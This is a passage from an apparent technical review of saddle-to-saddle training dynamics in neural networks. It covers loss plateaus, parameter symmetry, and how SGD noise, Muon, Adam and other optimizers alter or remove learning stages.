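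Rawal and DeWeese provide a way to measure this departure. They proved that the difference between the squared sizes of neighbouring layers, which stays constant in linear and ReLU networks, changes in other networks at a rate that depends on zσ′(z) − σ(z). For tanh, this quantity is about −⅔z³ near zero, which gives −7 × 10⁻⁷ at z = 0.01, but it reaches −0.34 at z = 1. The linear theory therefore describes the escape from the origin well and becomes unreliable as the network starts to learn something substantial.

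In the tanh simulation by Zhang and colleagues, the weights became rank one before the first drop, as expected, but they say their theory cannot predict what happens after that drop. They conclude that tanh networks probably do not have saddle-to-saddle dynamics in general. This is consistent with the older experiment by Saxe and colleagues, in which a tanh network learned the modes of a hierarchical dataset roughly in order, because a network can learn stronger modes first without stopping near a saddle point each time.

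Linear networks with one output also lack the sequence, because one hidden neuron is enough to compute any function they can represent. Increasing the effective width beyond one therefore can't reduce the loss further, and the loss drops only once, after the plateau at the origin. The same is true of linear networks with one input and of linear attention with merged keys and queries.

The joint first escape that Rawal and DeWeese found in deep nonlinear networks with one output has a related cause. Near the origin, the network responds only to the average of yx, a single vector that sums the contributions of all the features. Rawal and DeWeese proved that the wait before escape is inversely proportional to this vector's length, up to constant factors. For example, if the inputs are uncorrelated and two equally strong features point in directions 20 degrees apart, the vector has a relative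 length of 1.97 when the features have the same sign. When they have opposite signs, they mostly cancel and the length is only 0.35, which makes the wait nearly six times longer. A long first plateau can therefore occur because parts of the target cancel, even if none of them is weak. The proof covers only this first escape. Later stages remain possible because a nonlinear network may need more than one neuron even for a single output, as the ReLU networks with two drops did.

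### What is proved and what is conjectured

The results about the loss surface are general. They hold for networks of any depth built from layers of interchangeable units, for any training data and for any sufficiently smooth loss. The account of how training moves across that surface is much more limited:

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Fixed points of narrow networks reappear in wider ones | Theorem, any depth |
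| Redundant units stay redundant | Theorem, any depth |
| Unequal mode strengths separate directions | Theorem for the approximate equations near the origin, two-layer linear networks |
| Unequal starting weights separate units | Derived by estimating sizes near the origin, two-layer quadratic networks with one output |
| Training then reaches the next saddle point and repeats | Heuristic argument and simulations |
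| The lowest-order term of φ predicts the type of separation in deep networks | Conjecture, consistent with simulations |
| The list of fixed points and invariant manifolds is complete | Open |

Proving the fifth claim requires showing how close to an invariant manifold training must be to reach the next saddle point before drifting away. It is also hard to predict which saddle point comes next. A linear network with D modes has a separate saddle point for every choice of r modes, so a network with four modes has six of rank two. Zhang and colleagues ask whether the current saddle point alone determines the next. In the diagonal linear network it does not, because the next jump also depends on the correlations built up since training began.

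Deeper networks raise the question of which layer gains a unit when the function becomes more complex. Simulations of deep linear, ReLU, convolutional and attention networks showed stages. The first layer had an effective width of one on the intermediate plateau and two at the end. Networks may also add whole layers. Zhang and colleagues gave four-layer networks a skip connection, which carries a signal past one or more layers. The skipped layers could stay near zero while the others learned, so a network that skipped two layers trained much like a two-layer network, with shorter plateaus. Transformers have skip connections throughout, and their effective depth could in principle grow similarly, but the theory does not yet describe how.

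### Does a plateau reveal a simpler network?

If the list of fixed points were complete under reasonable assumptions, anyone who saw a plateau could conclude that the network was computing a function that a narrower network could also compute, and could look for that narrower network in the weights. Zhang and colleagues suggest using plateaus this way, but they have not ruled out other fixed points, including some that exist only for particular datasets.

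A nearly flat loss can also occur where there is no fixed point. Martinelli and colleagues found long channels in the loss surface along which the loss falls extremely slowly. In a channel, the incoming weights of two neurons become almost equal, while their outgoing weights grow without limit in opposite directions. Take neurons with incoming weights of 1.01 and 0.99 and outgoing weights of 50 and −50. Together they output

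50σ(1.01x) − 50σ(0.99x) ≈ xσ′(x).

This is the input multiplied by the slope of the activation function, which a single neuron of the original kind generally can't compute. The two neurons look like duplicates because their incoming weights match, but merging them would destroy the function. Training from ordinary random starting weights reached such channels with substantial probability in both shallow and deep networks, and more often when the target function was rough. Martinelli and colleagues note that the channels look like flat minima unless they are inspected carefully.

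Networks do not always learn useful structure after a plateau, either. *Plateaus, Optima, and Overfitting in Multi-Layer Perceptrons* (2026) reports a small experiment with 100 training examples in which training first stalled near a singular region, where some of the weights are redundant. It then moved slowly near the best solution before leaving for an overfitted one. Runs with and without noise in the targets were almost identical early on, so the network fitted the noise only in the later stages. Leaving the last flat region may therefore add complexity that makes the network worse on new data.

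Even when a plateau does correspond to a simpler function, replacing the wide network with the narrow one could change what happens next. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (Singh, De Llanza and Buckley, 2026) studies the product of k unknown signs out of D. Once the relevant signs are known, a network can represent this product with a number of tanh neurons proportional to k, however large D is. Finding those signs can require a much greater variety of neurons. Singh and colleagues also use the term "effective width", but for the number of independent functions needed to approximate the activity of all the hidden neurons. If each gradient averages over N fresh examples and the first-layer weights start nonnegative, this number times N must reach about D^(k−1) before the gradient reveals the target, ignoring constants and logarithms. For three signs out of 100, that threshold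 is 10,000, and a network with ten times the effective width needs only a tenth as many examples per gradient to reach it.

Their lower bound applies to any method that leaves the first layer unchanged when the measured gradient is zero. It shows that the simplest network able to compute the current output may lack the variety needed to learn the next piece. During a plateau, what the network can learn next depends on its dormant units, as it did in the ReLU networks that got stuck after early alignment.

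### The claim that the pattern is universal

Ziyin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Parameter Symmetry Breaking and Restoration Determines the Hierarchical Learning in AI Systems*, hypothesize that jumps between states with more and less parameter symmetry dominate the learning dynamics of neural networks in general. A parameter symmetry is a change to the weights that leaves the network's function the same, such as swapping two neurons. The weights are symmetric if the change leaves them the same too, which for a swap means that the two neurons are identical. Learning breaks symmetries, while weight decay and noise from small training batches can restore them.

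To support this, they trained a network from small starting weights to imitate another network, and measured the distances between pairs of neurons. The distances began at around 10⁻⁴ and crossed a chosen threshold at the same times as the loss dropped quickly. The hypothesis predicts this, but it is weak evidence that the symmetry caused the stages. Neurons that grow from almost nothing into different functions must move apart, whatever makes them grow, and the loss falls because they have grown. Ziyin and colleagues also cite work in which removing symmetries seemed to remove the saddle points between trained solutions. That work concerns the loss surface between the ends of different runs, not the path that training takes from its start.

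Zhang and colleagues present their theory as support for this hypothesis, and the part about the loss surface does support it, since any layer of interchangeable units has these nested fixed points and invariant manifolds. But their exceptions count against the claim that training generally jumps from one to the next. Swapping two neurons leaves the function unchanged in tanh networks, linear networks with one output, and networks that start from large random weights, yet none of these generally goes through the full sequence. Ziyin and colleagues acknowledge that symmetry may not be enough without regularization or noise, that it may not be necessary for some of the phenomena, and that something more fundamental may lie behind it. Every standard transformer has interchangeable neurons and attention heads, so we cannot predict from the symmetry alone whether a particular training run will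 go through stages.

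## How the optimizer changes the stages

Most theory so far assumes gradient flow on the full training set. Developers instead train large models on small random batches, using optimizers that rescale each step, such as Adam and, more recently, Muon. In linear networks, random batches delay the stages without changing their order, while Muon removes the stages. The evidence on Adam is less complete.

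### Noise from random batches

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a new random batch at each step. The estimate is right on average, but a single batch can move the weights too far, not far enough, or in a slightly wrong direction. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (Corlouer, Semler and colleagues, 2026) works out how this noise affects each mode.

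They assume whitened Gaussian inputs and fresh examples at every step, and they replace the discrete steps with a continuous random path. They also assume that the weights stay aligned with the modes and balanced, so that all layers contribute equally to each mode. In a network with L layers, the strength w that the network gives to a mode of strength s then follows

dw = L w^(2−2/L) (s − w) dt + √D dB,

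apart from a correction proportional to β, the learning rate divided by the batch size. The first term is the gradient-flow equation. In the second, dB is a random kick and D is the diffusion, which sets the size of the kicks. If the targets contain no noise,

D = 2β [L w^(2−2/L) (s − w)]².

The bracket is the speed of the mode under gradient flow, so the random motion is strong only when learning is fast. This happens because each example pushes the mode in the same direction as the full gradient, with a strength that depends on how much of the mode's input pattern the example contains. A mode near zero therefore gets almost no random motion, and a fully learned one gets none. This helps explain why the noise does not change the order in which the modes are learned.

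In simulations by Corlouer and colleagues, SGD learned the modes from strongest to weakest, as gradient descent did, but took longer. The continuous model did not capture the size of the delay. In one comparison, SGD needed about 200 units of time to learn every mode, while a simulation of the model needed about 30.

They also found that the diffusion along a mode peaks before the mode is fully learned, but the peak comes too late to give early warning of a drop in the loss. The formula puts it at w = s/2 with two layers and at w = 0.6s with four, when the mode's share of the loss has already fallen by 75 or 84 percent. The peak is also much lower for weak modes. With two layers, it is 81 times lower for a mode of strength 1 than for one of strength 3. It disappears if the noise in the targets has a standard deviation above half the mode's strength. Measuring the diffusion along a mode also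 requires knowing the mode's input and output patterns in advance.

The assumptions of balance and alignment held only partly when Corlouer and colleagues tested them. In runs that started from ordinary random weights, the layers never became as balanced as in runs that started balanced. Most of the mixing between modes stayed small, but some of it peaked just as the network was learning modes. The measured diffusion still rose and fell much as the formula predicts, and its peak grew in proportion to β.

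### Muon gives every direction the same speed

Muon treats each weight matrix as a whole. It averages the gradient over recent steps, decomposes the result into singular vectors and singular values, USVᵀ, and then sets every nonzero singular value to one:

W ← W − η UVᵀ,

where η is the learning rate. In practice it uses a fast approximation to this decomposition. Theorists usually study spectral gradient descent, a simplified version with the exact decomposition and no averaging.

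Muon is already used to train large models. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) lists two examples, the large language model DeepSeek-V4 and nanochat, a low-cost open-source chatbot project. It also cites the developers of GLM-5, another language model, who found that Muon worked better when applied to each attention head separately.

To see what the update does, take the two-layer network with modes of strength 3 and 1, and let all the aligned weights start at 0.001. The gradient for each layer has singular values of about 0.003 and 0.001. Simplified Muon replaces both values with 1. In each layer, the weight for each mode then grows at a constant rate of 1, so the mode's strength is about t² until it reaches its target:

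| Time | Strong mode | Weak mode | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 5.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 4.06 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.00 |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 1 | 0.28 |
| 1.73 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The network learns both modes at once and completes the weaker one first, since a mode of strength s takes time proportional to √s. After a slow start, the loss falls without any further plateau. Smaller starting weights barely matter, because a weight takes only a thousandth of a unit of time to grow from a millionth to a thousandth.

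The two optimizers also pass through different functions on the way to the same solution. Gradient descent plateaus at the rank-one matrix with 1.5 in every entry. Simplified Muon reaches the identity matrix at t = 1, which copies each input to its own output. The identity matrix has rank two, so with Muon the network never stops at a function that a single hidden neuron could compute.

Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues had already derived this equal growth in *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization* (2025), and found that depth brings the completion times closer together. In the example, the strong mode takes 1.73 times as long as the weak one with two layers, but only 1.32 times as long with four. Under gradient descent, depth instead moves the completion times further apart. *Muon learns balanced solutions in matrix factorization without slow saddle-to-saddle dynamics* (2026)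 likewise finds that Muon avoids the slow stages.

Constant speed becomes a drawback once a mode is almost learned, because Muon still takes a full-sized step to correct the tiny remaining error. In simulations by Dragutinović and colleagues, learned modes kept oscillating around their targets, even with averaging over recent steps.

### All attention heads at once

Dragutinović and colleagues extended the analysis to the linear attention model that learns regression from context, which gradient flow trains one head at a time. Under spectral gradient flow, all the heads grow together. With long prompts, a component of variance λ is learned in time λ^(−1/3), so components with variances of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 finish at times 1.36, 1.49, 1.71 and 2.15. Components with larger variance still finish first, because they need smaller weights, but the times are much closer than under gradient flow,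 where the wait for the last component would be 16 times the wait for the first if the starting weights were equal.

The proof assumes that each head starts aligned with one component. Gradient flow produces this alignment during the plateau, but spectral gradient flow does not, because it grows the weights equally in every direction. In simulations without the assumption, the heads still grew together. With 20 heads and two components to learn, gradient descent activated two heads and Muon activated all 20.

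### What changes when the order is lost

If a network learns everything at once, it may also find a different solution. Dragutinović and colleagues tested this in three small experiments.

The first experiment used handwritten digits with a bright marker pixel whose position also indicated the correct digit. A small convolutional network was trained for 10 epochs with either SGD or Muon, then tested on images without the marker and on images where the marker pointed to the wrong digit. The SGD network relied on the digit's shape for longer, and still favoured the shape at the end of training when the two cues conflicted. The Muon network started using the marker earlier and ended up favouring it. With a brighter marker, the advantage reversed, because the marker became the stronger feature and SGD learned it first.

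This reversal helps reconcile the result with earlier work in Muon's favour. Vasudeva and colleagues coloured the digits so that colour matched the digit in 99 percent of the training images. This made colour the dominant feature, and learning the dominant feature first helps only if it is the right one to learn. Muon improved sooner on the images where colour was misleading.

The second experiment used a routing task with seven input domains and seven output domains. Each input domain encoded the same four items in its own way, and a shared 64 × 64 layer connected the domains. The network was trained on 14 of the 49 input-output domain pairs. With SGD, it also gave the right outputs for the other 35, and its shared layer had a rank of about four, the number of items. With spectral gradient descent, it fitted the 14 pairs perfectly but failed on the rest, and its shared layer had a much higher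 effective rank. Under gradient descent, a hidden direction that serves many pairs gets a larger gradient than one that serves a single pair, so it grows first. Spectral gradient descent removes that advantage by setting the gradient's singular values to one.

In the third, a transformer with two layers and two heads per layer learned to count around a cycle of eight numbers in jumps of fixed size. It trained on jumps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3 for 40,000 steps, in batches of 512 sequences. When trained with SGD, it predicted sequences with the unseen jump of −2 nearly as well as those with a jump of 2. It did poorly on the unseen jump when trained with Muon, Adam or AdamW.

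The transformer result is fragile, since SGD also failed on the unseen jump when Dragutinović and colleagues switched to cross-entropy loss, added layer normalization or feedforward layers, or reduced the rank of the heads. Most language models have the first three. Muon also failed with a single head per layer, so learning several heads at once cannot be the whole explanation. But AdamW did better on the unseen jump when the researchers switched on the weights gradually, one head at a time. This supports the idea that order matters, though the outcome depended heavily on the learning rate. Introducing the jumps gradually did not help Muon.

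### Does Adam keep the stages?

Adam divides each weight's average gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's size. Without the averaging, the result is roughly the gradient's sign, so theorists often study sign descent, which moves every weight at the same speed. In *Optimizer Geometry Sets the Pace*, Sabanayagam and Lucey (2026) show that if each mode corresponds to its own weights, sign descent follows the same equation as simplified Muon and has no stages.

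Adam also adds a small constant ε to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. In a simplified version of Adam, a weight with gradient g moves at speed |g|/(|g| + ε). It behaves like sign descent when |g| is much larger than ε, and like gradient descent when |g| is much smaller. The size of ε can therefore determine whether the plateaus return.

Depth makes this more likely, because the gradient near the origin is a product of more small weights. With the usual ε of 10⁻⁸, their formula gives an extra delay of only 0.005 units of time for a mode of strength 1 in a four-layer network whose weights start at 0.001, compared with about one unit for the growth. If the weights start at 10⁻⁵, the delay is 50 units for that mode and about 17 for a mode of strength 3, so the stages return. With two layers, the delay is negligible at either starting size.

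Their framework covers two other optimizers as well. Shampoo rescales steps using the accumulated history of the gradients, and K-FAC corrects for an estimate of the curvature. For aligned, balanced networks with at least two layers, the results are:

| Optimizer | Does the wait grow without limit as the starting weights shrink? | Order of learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | Yes | Stronger modes first |
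| Muon, sign descent | No | Together; weaker modes finish first |
| Simplified Adam | Yes, once gradients fall below ε | Like gradient descent below ε, like sign descent above it |
| Shampoo | Yes | Stronger modes first, but later ones catch up |
| K-FAC without damping | No | All modes approach their targets at the same relative rate |

Without damping, K-FAC makes a deep network learn like a one-layer network. Adding damping, a constant that stabilizes K-FAC's correction to the gradient, restores the delay before the network learns small modes.

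Sign descent and Muon are no longer equivalent when the modes mix several weights. Suppose a one-layer network has to learn the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). Sign descent first raises all four entries together until they reach 1, which builds only the strong mode. It then raises the two diagonal entries to 2, which completes both modes. Muon would grow both modes together from the beginning. Results for sign descent therefore do not establish what Adam does in an ordinary network.

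More direct evidence suggests that Adam usually weakens the order without always removing the saddle points:

- Jacobs, Zhou and Burkholz (2026), in *Never Saddle for Reparameterized Steepest Descent as Mirror Flow*, found that sign descent left saddle points faster than gradient flow in deep diagonal networks. In their fine-tuning experiments, Adam escaped saddle points where SGD with a small learning rate did not. This is hard to square with the evidence that fine-tuning is close to lazy, where saddle points should matter little.
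- *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) compared the two on two-layer ReLU networks. Gradient descent learned a straight boundary between the classes, while Adam used more varied features and learned a curved one.
- In a network that learns to map functions to functions, *The Error of Deep Operator Networks Is the Sum of Its Parts* (2026) measured the error mode by mode. Adam substantially reduced the error on about 30 modes and gradient descent on only the first ten, though Adam still learned the modes at different rates.
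- *Loss Landscape Features That Make Adam Stall* (2026) gives a counterexample from fitting an image, where Adam made good progress at first but then stalled at a saddle point. Rescaling the steps can compensate for uneven curvature, but the saddle points remain.

The last case agrees with the experiments by Achour and colleagues, in which Adam quickly left strict saddle points but lingered near non-strict ones. None of this work studies the full Adam algorithm, with its running averages, starting from small random weights in a setting where gradient flow is known to visit a sequence of saddle points. That experiment would be the most direct test of whether the stages still occur under Adam.

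### Large learning rates and weight decay

The evidence on large learning rates mostly concerns the solution training reaches. Corlouer and colleagues leave finite step sizes out of their theory, but they cite work in which SGD with large steps favoured networks with sparser features. They also cite experiments on convolutional networks and transformers that saw each example only once, where switching from high to low noise partway through training led to the same solution as low noise throughout. Neither result shows whether large steps would make the plateaus less distinct or cause training to skip some of them.

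Weight decay can change the path of training as well as its endpoint. Corlouer and colleagues cite work reporting that, in deep linear networks with weight decay, SGD noise can move the weights from a higher rank to a lower one but not back. Such a network could lose structure during training as well as gain it. For sign descent, Jacobs and colleagues found that AdamW-style weight decay needs deeper networks to produce sparse solutions, whereas ordinary weight decay can make deep networks extremely sparse. In the counting task, raising Muon's weight decay to 0.1 or 0.2 did not help the model predict the unseen jump. None of these results establishes whether the plateaus remain when weight decay is combined with Adam or Muon.

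Optimizers can also differ greatly in how fast they remove unwanted structure. Suppose a two-layer linear network starts with a mode of strength 0.01 that the target does not contain. By the equations of Sabanayagam and Lucey, gradient flow takes 450 units of time to reduce it to 0.001, while simplified Muon removes it entirely in 0.1 units. A checkpoint from a gradient-descent run could therefore contain unwanted modes that a Muon run would already have removed.

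### The same network with and without stages

In the two-mode example, with the same network, data and starting weights, the loss has two separate drops under gradient descent but one continuous fall under simplified Muon. The number of stages therefore depends on the optimizer as well as the model, data and initialization. An architecture whose loss falls in stages under SGD may not show stages under Muon, and a task with several parts can still produce a smooth loss curve under Muon.

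A single training run can also combine several of these dynamics. In the digit experiment, Dragutinović and colleagues trained some of the network's parameters with Muon and the rest with Adam, so a complete theory of either optimizer would describe how only some of them were trained.
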